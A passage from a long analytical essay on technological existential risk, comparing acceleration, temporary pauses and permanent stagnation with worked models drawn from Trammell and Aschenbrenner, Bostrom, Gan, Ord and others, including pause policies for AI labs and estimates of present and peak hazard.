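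*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a bleaker picture of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though reaching that goal has negative expected value for them. Giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on the chance of doom if they succeed depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Shulman's point therefore holds only for some races, and a society can't rely on growth alone to make the competitors cautious.

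Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their policy results assume optimal policy, and that a bad enough policy failure could reverse them. They say slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of becoming richer and more careful sooner. This fairly describes what a critic has to show, but it shouldn't make growth the default, because the model assumes how governments respond to danger as they get richer and doesn't test whether they behave that way.

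People also draw different lessons from the same wealth effect. 2PM writes that "growth builds its own seatbelts" and treats this as a reason to speed up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* observes that a richer society in these models shifts its priorities from growth to safety, and treats this as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

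Trammell and Aschenbrenner's position requires both faster growth and regulation. They stress that they aren't arguing against regulation, because faster growth helps in their model largely by bringing forward "the day when regulation is severe". They note that readers might take the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto to oppose ever setting x far below 1. If growth is faster but there is no regulation, x stays at 1 and the hazard never comes down.

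## Waiting so that safety work can lower the peak

In the planner's model, growth makes people safer by making them richer. Safety may also improve just because time passes, as researchers learn to handle a dangerous technology before anyone builds it. A society at the foot of the mountain could then wait for the mountain to get lower before crossing it.

Waiting has a price, because the society keeps facing the present hazard δ0. Suppose it waits w years before it climbs, and let M(w) be the crossing risk after w years of safety work. If the far side is equally safe whenever the society gets there, the risk it can influence is

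X = δ0 × w + M(w)

Waiting another year adds δ0 to the first term and reduces the second. So the society should keep waiting as long as another year lowers M by more than δ0.

Suppose M starts at 0.5, as on the ten-step mountain, safety work halves it every ten years, and δ0 is 0.01% a year. The first year of waiting lowers M by about 0.034, more than 300 times the 0.0001 of risk that it adds. Each further year lowers M by less. After about 84 years, M is down to 0.0014 and another year would lower it by only 0.0001, which is no more than the risk that year would add, so the society should cross. By then the wait has added 0.0084, so the total risk is 0.0099, or about a 1% chance of catastrophe.

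The table compares this with crossing at once and with stopping for good, assuming that the far side is safe.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Stop for good | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Wait 84 years, then cross | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Stopping for good is safer than crossing at once for any date in the next 5,000 years. But it is safer than waiting and then crossing only for dates between about year 84 and year 99, and never by more than 0.05 percentage points.

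A higher peak hardly changes the result. If M starts at 5, crossing at once would almost certainly end in catastrophe, but waiting 118 years lowers the total risk to 1.3%. Each doubling of the peak adds ten years to the wait and 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. The commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* was therefore right that a peak far above the present hazard is a reason to hold back. But if safety work can lower the peak, the commenter's remedy of stagnation goes too far.

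The rule covers only the year ahead. If safety work achieved nothing for ten years and then suddenly halved M, a society that judged each year separately would stop waiting in the first year. It would avoid 0.001 of risk at the foot of the mountain but miss a reduction of 0.25. A better test is whether some length of wait would reduce risk by more than it adds.

### When waiting buys less

The 84 years depend on a safe present and steady progress. The next table varies both, with M starting at 0.5 in every row.

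| Present hazard | Time for safety work to halve M | Best wait | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 10 years | 84 years | 1% |
| 0.1% a year | 10 years | 51 years | 6% |
| 1% a year | 10 years | 18 years | 28% |
| 3.5% a year or more | 10 years | None | 39% |
| 0.01% a year | 2 years | 22 years | 0.2% |
| 0.01% a year | 50 years | 306 years | 4% |
| 0.01% a year | 500 years | About 1,400 years | 19% |
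| 0.01% a year | 3,500 years or more | None | 39% |

So Aschenbrenner's premise that the present is already dangerous matters here too. At 1% a year, a pause of nearly two decades still helps, but most of the danger remains. In the lower half of the table, slower progress lengthens the best wait, until waiting is no longer worthwhile. A society whose safety research is going badly may therefore have to wait for centuries, and it still ends up with more risk.

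Every row also assumes that researchers can keep halving the risk at the same pace, even though they are working on a technology nobody has built. Suppose instead that they run out of useful work after 20 years, with M at 0.125. The society should then cross, with a total risk of about 12%. If it kept to its original plan of waiting the full 84 years, it would add another 0.0064 to the cumulative risk without lowering M any further.

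It might do better to climb a little and wait again. Suppose the next technology is fairly mild, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, and gives researchers something new to study, so that M starts halving every ten years again. Another 31 years at that level would bring the total risk to a little under 5%. This works only if the level where it waits is much safer than the levels above. On the ten-step mountain, where every step is equally dangerous, stopping partway always raises the total risk at this rate of progress, because a year on any step adds more risk than a year of safety work removes from the steps ahead.

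### Safety that comes with the calendar

If safety comes mostly from new technology, a pause stalls safety work and delays protections as well as dangers. Speeding up is a mistake if safety improves over time regardless of technology.

In the counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safeguards improve with calendar time, and the hazard rate at time t is technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows like (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1, so it is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible. The technologies are the same in every case, but a faster society reaches them when safeguards have improved less.

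A pause has the opposite effect. If a society stays at its starting level for 100 years and then grows with k at 0.5, its cumulative risk falls from 2 to about 1.15, and its chance of lasting forever rises from 14% to 32%. Never growing at all would be slightly better still, because in this example later technologies are always more dangerous, so growth never leads to safer ones.

Neither side has settled the factual question of how much real safety depends on calendar time. Laws, treaties and habits of caution plausibly do, because people need years to argue about them. Vaccine platforms and methods for inspecting AI systems are harder to classify, because progress on them takes both time and better tools.

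### How long individuals and the species should wait

In 2021, Damon Binder worked out how to time a pause before launching superintelligence, and Gan and Bostrom both build on his result. As Bostrom summarises it, Binder weighs the background risk that accumulates before launch against the one-off risk of the launch. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

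This restates the waiting rule. The chance that the launch goes well is e^(−M), so lowering M by 0.0001 raises that chance by 0.01% of its value. If the chance of disaster at launch falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch once the chance of disaster falls to about 1%.

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the lifespans of people alive today, whose background hazard is far higher. If the chance of disaster starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's best wait is 9.4 years, at which point the chance is still about 19%. If the extinction hazard is 0.01% a year and the only goal is the survival of the species, the rule gives a wait of about 60 years and a chance of disaster of about 0.1%. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore differ by half a century on when to launch it.

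In Bostrom's tables, as in the one above, the best wait first lengthens and then shortens as safety progress slows. With an initial 80% chance of disaster, the best wait is 1.9 years if that chance falls by 90% a year, 4.6 years if it falls by 50%, 13.8 years if it falls by 10% and 14.3 years if it falls by 1%. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, people should launch at once, because they would die before waiting reduced the risk much.

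Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the case with the 9.4-year wait, a 3% discount rate lengthens it to 11.3 years, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait at the same rate shrinks to 6.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner. A lower risk of death while waiting also lengthens the wait. Bostrom imagines that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Fifty more years of safety work would then expose people to about as much risk of death as less than ten years would now.

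Bostrom also considers that safety work may stall for lack of anything to work on. In a more detailed model, researchers make moderate progress before the first system capable of superintelligence exists, because they can study only its precursors. Once they have the system itself, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then less and less. Bostrom summarizes the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For many initial levels of risk, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years between building the system and launching it. In some cases it is also worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the more productive one sooner.

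This is again a resting place partway up the mountain, and the same condition applies. Bostrom assumes the burst of safety progress, which is plausible, but nobody has observed it. He also thinks the world may be more dangerous at that point, because systems just short of superintelligence could spread the means to make bioweapons or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. In his model for individuals, the best pause gets somewhat shorter if the background death rate doubles when the pause begins. The model does not cover how much the extinction hazard rises, which someone concerned with extinction would want to know.

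### A year of learning before the climb

Gan works through a pause in much more detail, for a single AI lab. The regulator wants to make two promises. One is a risk ceiling, a limit on the hazard in any month. The other is a deadline, which says that no new level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. (The deadline is there because a rival might overtake the lab.)

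At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. Safety research accumulates knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. At the pace Gan assumes, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share lowers all later hazard by 8.3%, so the hazard halves about every eight months.

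At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a cumulative risk of 1.386. Under the waiting rule, an immediate pause is clearly justified, because a month of ordinary safety research at the start would remove about 0.119 from the risk ahead, while keeping the first model running for that month would add about 0.002. A 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

However, that 40% is the AI Futures Project's own judgment about what a system of safety checks would achieve, not evidence that pausing works. Gan chose the 8.3% to reproduce it. The calculation shows what follows from that judgment, including what happens if it is too optimistic.

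The value of waiting falls as the lab advances, because its existing models become more dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead. About three quarters of the risk comes in the last three of the 18 months. Pausing with the usual safety effort stops being worthwhile just before month 16.

Under Gan's rule, among pauses followed by the same path of development, the best length is always either zero or the full 12 months that the deadline allows. When early knowledge keeps its value, the rule holds because safety research makes the current model safer in the same proportion as later ones, so if waiting was worthwhile in the first month, it still is in the twelfth. In the 84-year example, by contrast, the wait eventually ended because the present hazard stayed fixed, as it would if it came from nuclear weapons.

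The policy Gan studies most closely is "learn-then-replay". For 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research and makes no capability progress. It then follows its original 18-month development path, reaching every milestone exactly a year late. Because its computing power quadruples during the year of waiting, this path takes only 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the lab spends the other 87.5% on safety.

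If safety research is as productive as Gan's central case assumes, this policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe. The 8% in the paper's abstract assumes that research is only 0.69 times as productive, the lowest level at which the policy keeps the monthly hazard under the ceiling. Gan compares that 8% with 75%, the chance of catastrophe at full speed with central-case productivity. Full speed would be more dangerous at the lower productivity, so the comparison understates how much the policy helps.

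Waiting means that customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all the value of the lab's services over two years and 13% over five. If development at full speed would take 36 months rather than 18, the five-year loss is 43%. A regulator who was confident of the central case could reduce the five-year loss to 4.1% by choosing a version with seven and a half months of learning, which leaves an 8% risk. Gan reports both the lost service and the extinction risk but does not estimate how much service a percentage point of that risk is worth.

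This depends mostly on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard from merely existing would be 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved nearly six times. Even a lab that did only safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in all, and the deadline leaves 30 months for everything. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, the halvings alone take more than 30 months, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

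A regulator who imposes the ceiling anyway may do harm. At half the assumed productivity, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling delays by 25 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6.6 percentage points higher than at full speed. The risk rises because the lab is exposed to dangerous models for a long time and learns little during the delay.

An early pause is a much safer choice. If a year of safety research proves worthless and the lab then repeats its old path, the extra year with the first model adds only 0.028 to cumulative risk. If the research works as assumed, the pause removes far more risk than that. This asymmetry is probably the strongest argument for pausing early, and it holds even if the 8.3% is quite uncertain.

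Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause mainly because they make different assumptions about how useful early research is. In Gan's main scenario, knowledge gained on a weak model protects fully against a strong one, so the lab should pause at the start. A 12-month pause then, with the capability researchers' computing power moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. When Gan instead assumes that half the knowledge goes out of date as the models advance and that research on the final models is three times as productive, the best time to pause moves to month 9. Pausing then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 30% from pausing at the start.

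### Flattening the curve without slowing down

The reply in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* proposed flattening the curve, which would lower the mountain without any delay. If growth continues at the same pace, people must consume less to free up the extra resources for safety. The curve would get lower but not wider, because society would still reach each technology on the same date as before.

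Suppose the climb will begin in 20 years unless there is a pause, and safety work halves M every ten years, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.125 by then. If the work went twice as fast, M would fall to 0.031 by the start of the climb. A 20-year pause with the usual effort would achieve the same reduction, but would mean 20 more years at the foot. Extra effort can therefore replace extra time if more money speeds up safety work.

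Gan assumes that using more computing power for safety speeds up a lab's safety learning, but with diminishing returns. Half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from studying models the lab has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power used for it. Under these assumptions, doubling the pace of learning takes nine times the computing power, and devoting all of the lab's computing power to safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

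Even so, a moderate shift can lower the risk considerably. Suppose the lab raises the safety share from 5% to 25%, takes the increase entirely from serving customers and develops at full speed. Gan's equations then give about a 46% chance of catastrophe, down from 75% and not much worse than the 40% from a year's pause with the usual safety effort. Unlike slowing down, this shift can't raise the risk if the safety research turns out to be useless. Customers would lose some service, but the lab would still pass through the same models on the same dates.

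Flattening therefore looks like the first thing to try, and it can be combined with a pause. In learn-then-replay, for example, the lab waits for a year and then uses most of its computing power for safety during the climb.

### Waiting to find out how high the peak is

Waiting can help even if it doesn't lower the mountain, because people may learn how high it is. Suppose that M is either 0.05 or 1, with equal chances, and that nothing can change it. A society discounts welfare at 1% a year and expects life to be twice as good on the far side. If it crosses at once, it faces a 34% chance of catastrophe, which it should accept if its only alternative is never to cross. But if waiting ten years would reveal M, it should wait, then cross if M is 0.05 and stay where it is if M is 1. That plan is worth about 6% more than crossing at once.

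The information is valuable only because the society is willing to stay where it is. A society that wanted to last forever would cross either mountain, so learning which one it faced would help only if it could then reduce the danger.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how to regulate a technology when people learn about its dangers both by waiting and by using it. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and it cannot undo what it has scaled up. Using more of the technology risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about the harms or gains too much from success.

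Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives the regulator a better worst-case guarantee than an adaptive speed limit, whatever the company privately learns and however skewed its incentives are. At each date, the regulator sets the highest level the technology may reach, and revises it as evidence comes in. The limit follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. If the number of technology levels is finite, this is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would always still want to follow later.

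The company is less cautious than the regulator. If it goes more slowly than the limit allows, it is keeping the option to hold back in case bad news arrives, which also benefits the regulator. The regulator therefore only needs to stop the company from going too fast.

In their main model, however, the only downside of waiting at the starting level is delay. The model has no δ0, so its result is about how to write a speed limit, not whether slowing down lowers total risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo also sketch an extension in which a dangerous technology can become safe over time as institutions, laws or safety research catch up with it, though this is harder once the technology is in wide use. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule, but the regulator now has a second reason to hold the technology at a low level, which is to give these safeguards time to catch up. The 84-year wait has the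 same rationale.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about fixed dates by adding safety tests to the model of superintelligence. In the new version, the people deciding on a launch don't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it doesn't. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they catch clearly terrible systems. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

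### Proposals to pace AI

Several proposals from 2026 apply the waiting rule to AI, though not in these terms. As Gan describes them, the AI Futures Project offers four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for safety and for customers, a requirement to do AI research with older models, and a cap on each company's risk, for example 1% a month. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that slowing capability gains could give safety research and testing an extra year or two.

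By the waiting rule, that year or two is worthwhile if it lowers the risk ahead by more than the existing models add in the meantime. A cap doesn't account for this, because it is set at a fixed hazard level regardless of what another month of research would achieve. Three companies that each stayed at the 1% cap for a year would together run a cumulative risk of 0.36. In Gan's scenario, about 1.25 of risk still lies ahead when the hazard reaches that level, so a year's wait there would have to lower the risk ahead by 29% to break even. Safety research at the assumed productivity would lower it by 64%. At a quarter of that productivity, the reduction would be 23%, and the companies should have paused earlier or kept going.

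## Whether a society can stop, and what stopping would cost

The commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* wondered about stopping growth permanently rather than pausing it for some years. Most of the examples so far assume that a society that stops faces the same small hazard every year and has no neighbours that keep growing. Neither assumption is safe, and even if both hold, stopping may give up most of what people hope the future contains.

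### Whether the hazard would stay low

The philosopher William MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to stagnation. According to a review in Reason, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he compares civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff who will eventually tire and fall if they stop, but can reach safety at the summit if they keep going.

MacAskill mostly has in mind a stall that nobody chooses. He explains in an interview with 80,000 Hours that new ideas keep getting harder to find, and that growth has held up only because the world has put exponentially more effort into research. In the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, he assumes that each doubling of technology takes four times as much research effort. Research effort can't keep growing exponentially once population levels off, unless AI takes over the research. In the book he put the chance of a slide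 into stagnation this century at one in three, which he later thought a little high. Now that AI does a growing share of research, that estimate looks even more like an overestimate. But a society that stops on purpose could face the same dangers as one that stalls.

He gives the example of a world that has learned to make weapons from engineered pathogens but not to defend against them. If it gets stuck there at a risk of 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 1 after a thousand years, which corresponds to a 63% chance of catastrophe. But this world, like the climber, stopped partway up the mountain. A society that stopped before the climb, while the risk was still low, could last a long time.

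A more serious problem for the risk mountain objection is that the hazard can rise while technology stands still. The technology level A describes what the most advanced laboratories can do, not how many others can do it too. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949, helped considerably by espionage. By 1959, according to the notes to What We Owe The Future, the two countries had more than 13,000 warheads. Some of the added danger came from new inventions such as the hydrogen bomb, but some came from more people building more of the weapons that already existed.

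Ordinary development could have a similar effect. More than 40% of the world's people live on less than $5.50 a day, and a halt at the frontier need not stop them from catching up with existing technology. As they do, more countries will be able to run the kind of laboratory that only a few can run today. A stagnant society can also run out of resources. A world that had stopped in the 1920s would have kept burning fossil fuels without developing good replacements.

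Suppose the hazard at the foot starts at δ0 and rises at a rate g each year. After T years, the stagnant society's cumulative risk is

δ0 × (e^(gT) − 1)/g

If the hazard instead falls at a rate s, the cumulative risk never exceeds δ0/s. The table compares stopping with crossing the ten-step mountain at once, where M is 0.5 and the far side is safe. As before, δ0 is 0.01% a year.

| Hazard after stopping | Stopping is safer for | Chance that the stagnant society lasts forever |
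|---|---|---|
| Rises 1% a year | About 390 years | 0% |
| Rises 0.1% a year | About 1,800 years | 0% |
| Stays the same | 5,000 years | 0% |
| Falls 0.01% a year | About 6,900 years | 37% |
| Falls 0.1% a year | Any period | 90% |
| Falls 1% a year | Any period | 99% |

If the hazard rises by 1% a year, too slowly to notice from year to year, the stagnant society's expected lifespan falls from 10,000 years to about 410. Asterisk's review of *What We Owe the Future* criticizes MacAskill's arguments, above all the one about stagnation, for relying on effects over millennia rather than centuries. That criticism is fair if the hazard stays constant, but if the hazard rises slowly, stopping can lose its advantage within a few centuries.

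Even a slow fall in the hazard at the foot can make stopping safer than crossing, however long the period, even if it is unlimited. This happens if δ0/s is less than M. In the example, s has to be above 0.02% a year, so the hazard must halve at least every 3,500 years or so. The earlier result that a society must cross to last forever therefore depends on the hazard at the foot never falling toward zero.

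Such a fall could come from safety work that Alex HT, commenting on leopold's 2019 draft, thought might continue after growth stopped, such as clean energy and better relations between the United States and China. Better relations don't require new technology, but clean energy does, so a society that keeps working on it has stopped only part of its technological development. This partial stop may be the best version of stopping, but someone would have to distinguish protective research from dangerous research for as long as it lasts.

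People in a stagnant society might also lose interest in safety. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) quotes MacAskill's worry that such a world would have less economic reason for critical thinking and scientific inquiry, and would select for values "favouring hierarchy and conformity". The economist Benjamin Friedman has argued that people cooperate when the economy is growing and bicker over shares when it isn't. MacAskill finds this plausible, but he has centuries in mind rather than years or decades, and in his book he takes no position on whether values would get better or worse. The evidence doesn't settle whether δ0 would rise or fall, and a small drift either way changes whether accelerated growth is worse than stagnation.

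### If others carry on

If one country or company stops, the mountain is still there for others to cross. Suppose the leader would have crossed with an M of 0.5, but an equally careful rival crosses at half the speed instead. If all the danger is state risk, the world spends 20 years on the dangerous steps instead of 10. M doubles to 1, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 39% to 63%. A less careful rival would raise the chance further.

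The result reverses if the danger comes from haste. With no state risk and ζ at 2, halving the speed lowers M to 0.25, so the leader makes the world safer by dropping out even if nobody follows. The leader's exit may also slow the rival. Soviet scientists relied partly on information spies took from the American programme to build their bomb, and a leader that has stopped produces no new secrets to steal. If the rival starts several years behind, the world also gets those years for safety work before the climb begins.

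Others might follow the leader's example, too. Let q be the chance that they do, M_L the crossing risk if the leader goes ahead, and M_R the crossing risk if the rival does. If the goal is to survive for T years, and any crossing would be over by then, the leader should stop if

q × e^(−δ0 × T) + (1 − q) × e^(−M_R) > e^(−M_L)

With M_L at 0.5, M_R at 1 and a horizon of 100 years, stopping is worthwhile only if q is above about 38%. If the rival is only slightly more dangerous than the leader, with M_R at 0.6, a 13% chance is enough. If the rival is no more dangerous, any chance of setting an example makes stopping worthwhile. "Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a good reason to continue only if the rival is much more dangerous and unlikely to be persuaded to stop, and rivals have an incentive to exaggerate both of these things about each other.

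An agreement to stop would be better than setting an example, but someone has to enforce it. MacAskill advises delaying events that could lock in one set of values for a very long time, such as the formation of a world government or the development of artificial general intelligence. AIER, a free-market think tank, objects that only a world government could impose a global delay. While only a few states or companies can take the next step, an agreement among them would be enough, so the objection overstates the difficulty. It becomes more accurate as more states and companies gain that ability.

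The agreement also has to last. MacAskill suggests in his notes that without artificial general intelligence no set of values can hold permanently, so over many thousands of years some culture will restart growth. He describes the risk from the stagnant period as "purely additive", because people who come out of it still face every danger they would have faced otherwise.

Suppose an agreement has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, and the world crosses as soon as it does. The agreement has a 37% chance of lasting a century. Humanity's chance of being alive then is about 75%, compared with 61% if it had crossed immediately and 99% if the agreement had been unbreakable. The agreement makes life safer for several generations, but humanity's long-run chance of survival is about 60%, slightly worse than if it had crossed immediately.

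This assumes that M is the same whenever the crossing happens, so "purely additive" is too pessimistic if people use the time for safety work and too optimistic if they let their institutions decay. Either way, if people can't make a stop permanent, it delays the crossing for an unknown length of time.

### Permanent stagnation as a catastrophe

Someone might conclude that the world needs an agreement nobody can break. On one influential view, that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

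Goff, in *Scale and Existential Risk*, sets out the definition that Bostrom gave in 2013. An existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom divides such risks into four classes:

- **Human extinction**, in a broad sense that includes any other life on Earth that might evolve intelligence.
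- **Permanent stagnation**, in which civilisation survives for a long time but can't advance beyond a level of technology far below the theoretical limit.
- **Flawed realisation**, in which civilisation reaches technological maturity in an irredeemably flawed form.
- **Subsequent ruination**, in which civilisation reaches a good maturity and then permanently loses it.

Bostrom's definition is broader than the one used so far, because it also counts a comfortable world that never advances again as an existential catastrophe. By this standard, a society that stops for good has no chance of avoiding catastrophe, while one that tries to cross the ten-step mountain to a safe and flourishing future has a 61% chance. The ranking is the same as for a society that wants to last forever, but it no longer depends on δ0, since staying at the foot would count as a catastrophe even if the foot were perfectly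 safe.

A society that stays at the foot of the risk mountain gives up nearly all of the value its future could hold, since it can expect only 10,000 years at today's quality of life. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of value at each moment. He notes that a typical species lasts about a million years, that the Earth will remain habitable for roughly a billion, and that people who reached other stars could last at least a thousand times longer than that. Life at any one time could also be far better than it is now.

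If the future beyond the mountain is worth R times as much as the future at the foot, crossing has the higher expected value as long as M is below ln(R). If R is a billion, the limit is about 20.7, so the society should cross even if its chance of survival is only slightly better than one in a billion. Few people would accept that conclusion. Goff observes that Bostrom treats the harm of an existential catastrophe as effectively infinite, which turns the calculation into a form of Pascal's Wager.

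Bostrom also argues, more modestly, that because we don't know which values are right, humanity should keep its options open, which he thinks means pursuing technological maturity. But extinction eliminates options at least as surely as stagnation does. For keeping options open, a delay that people can later end looks better than either a permanent stop or reckless growth.

People who care mainly about those now alive will prefer to stop, unless the far side offers the living something very large, such as the much longer lives in Bostrom's 2026 model. If eight billion people cross the ten-step mountain at once, the expected number of deaths is about 3.1 billion. If they stay at the foot for forty years, the expected number of deaths from catastrophe is about 32 million. In a Works in Progress essay, Aschenbrenner warns that people worried about their own safety might slow growth and leave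 later generations with more risk.

MacAskill tells 80,000 Hours that the usual case for giving extinction enormous weight assumes it is a moral loss if a happy person never comes to exist. Someone can reject that assumption and still care how well future people live. On this view, extinction is terrible mainly because of what it does to the people it kills, and a society at the foot of the risk mountain gives up much less by staying there. A stagnant world that slid into permanent dictatorship would still be a disaster, because future people would live badly.

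### Moving progress forward or back

Permanent stagnation is the extreme case of delay. Ord also asks what a small change in timing is worth, and the answer depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose all kinds of progress move forward by h years. Let v0 be the value of a year today and v1 the value of a year at the end of humanity's future. If the end comes on a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out, humanity skips h years at today's level and gains h years at the final level. The change is worth about

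(v1 − v0) × h

If the end moves forward too, because some technology causes it, humanity skips the same h years and gets nothing in return. The change is then worth about

−v0 × h

If life at the end is ten times as good as today, moving progress forward by a year gains the equivalent of nine of today's years in the first case and loses one in the second. The length of the future doesn't matter in either case. A delay has the opposite effect, so a year's delay is good if the end moves with progress. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a shorter essay by Ord, likens the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

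A permanent change of speed has much larger effects, because they grow with the length of the future. If humanity would otherwise last a million years and everything happens 1% faster, including the end, humanity loses about 9,900 years of average value. Ord doubts that many changes are of this kind. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so any one invention of it probably only brought forward something that would have happened anyway.

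Ord's second case seems to contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who find that acceleration never lowers the chance of long-term survival when danger depends on the level of technology. Ord's simple version moves a fixed end date, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model a society that skips a year also skips that year's risk. Ord acknowledges that skipping this risk could make an advancement good again.

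The two can be combined. Let V be the expected value of the whole future if society crosses. Skipping h years at the foot loses v0 × h but avoids a risk of δ0 × h of losing V, so the net gain is about

h × (δ0 × V − v0)

This is positive if V is greater than v0/δ0, the value of staying at the foot forever. So when all the danger is state risk and waiting doesn't lower the mountain, a society maximizing expected value should hurry if crossing is better than stopping and delay otherwise. In the ten-step example, if risk on the far side is at the natural rate and lives there are no better than today's, moving progress forward by a year gains about 52 years of life at today's quality. If the far side is as dangerous as the foot, the same change loses about 0.4 of a year.

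However, Ord thinks that advancing progress by a year might take something like the whole of humanity working for a year, and that realistic efforts would advance it by days.

Ord says that none of this directly undermines the claim that progress is better than stasis. A year's delay can be good even if staying forever is much worse than crossing. Suppose the foot is perfectly safe until a natural catastrophe in 870,000 years, and crossing leads to 100,000 years of life 100 times as good as today's, followed by a catastrophe of humanity's own making. Crossing is then worth more than eleven times as much as staying at the foot until the end. Each year of delay adds a year of life at today's quality, until about 770,000 years have passed. After that, each further year at the foot replaces a year of the much better life beyond it.

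## Estimates of present risk and peak risk

Most of the examples have used illustrative values of 0.01% a year for the present hazard and 0.5 for the crossing risk. Several people have tried to estimate the real values. Some give a present hazard rate. Others give the chance of a catastrophe over a century or an unspecified period, so their figures need converting before they can be placed on the same curve.

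### How dangerous the present is

In May 2020, in the forum discussion of leopold's draft, riceissa made an early estimate of the risk that would remain if growth stopped, to explain why the risk should fall so far. riceissa started from Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of about a 19% chance of a human-caused existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, then removed the parts for AI and unforeseen dangers and reduced the part for engineered pandemics by an unspecified amount. That left between 0.3% and 4% for the century. riceissa called this "a naive analysis", since stopping growth would change many other things too.

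Alex HT pointed out that a society facing a 1% risk every century would still expect to die out eventually, and riceissa conceded that "near zero" had been the wrong phrase. Trammell then replied with the guess mentioned earlier, that the present hazard is 1% a century and a halt might lower it to 0.8%. When riceissa asked where the 0.8% came from, Trammell explained that he had only put a number on a hunch that little of today's hazard comes from research under way.

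Trammell and riceissa agreed more than their exchange suggests. Trammell's 0.8% lies inside riceissa's range, so both pictured a risk mountain, with a risk of very roughly 1% a century for a world that stopped and 19% for one that carried on. A 19% chance over a century corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.21, or 0.21% a year on average, which is 21 times Trammell's figure for the present. Trammell disputed the idea that stopping would remove the present risk. A society that stopped at 0.8% a century would take about 2,600 years to accumulate the risk that Ord expects in one century.

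Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a present risk of 0.1% a year in their simulation, ten times Trammell's earlier guess. Stern had assumed the same 0.1% in the economics of climate change, to discount future welfare for the chance that humanity would no longer exist. At that rate, the present risk is already 9.5% per century, so Ord's 19% would require an average hazard only about twice today's, a smaller rise than the term "risk mountain" suggests.

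The evidence on natural extinction is better. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated limits on the risk from how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping it out each year, it would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be 10%, so a rate above that is unlikely. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests that the rate is likely below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. These limits also fit the extinction rates of other mammals, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think survivorship bias (only survivors can look back at their record) is unlikely to affect them much.

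The same reasoning gives almost no information about human-caused risk, because the record is so short. Humanity has survived 81 years since the first atomic bomb, and would have had a 10% chance of doing so even at a hazard of 2.8% a year, which is 280 times Trammell's guess and 28 times Stern's rate. Survival so far is therefore compatible with every present hazard proposed in this debate.

### The biological hill

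*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) weighs forecasts of danger against the benefits of progress by considering a one-year pause in science. In the study, a year of science eventually makes everyone 0.25% richer and slightly healthier, but the average person waits 74 years for these benefits, 20 for discoveries to become inventions and 54 for the inventions to spread around the world. The danger arrives sooner, in about 2037 or 2038, when small groups become able to engineer much deadlier viruses. The pause delays that date by a year.

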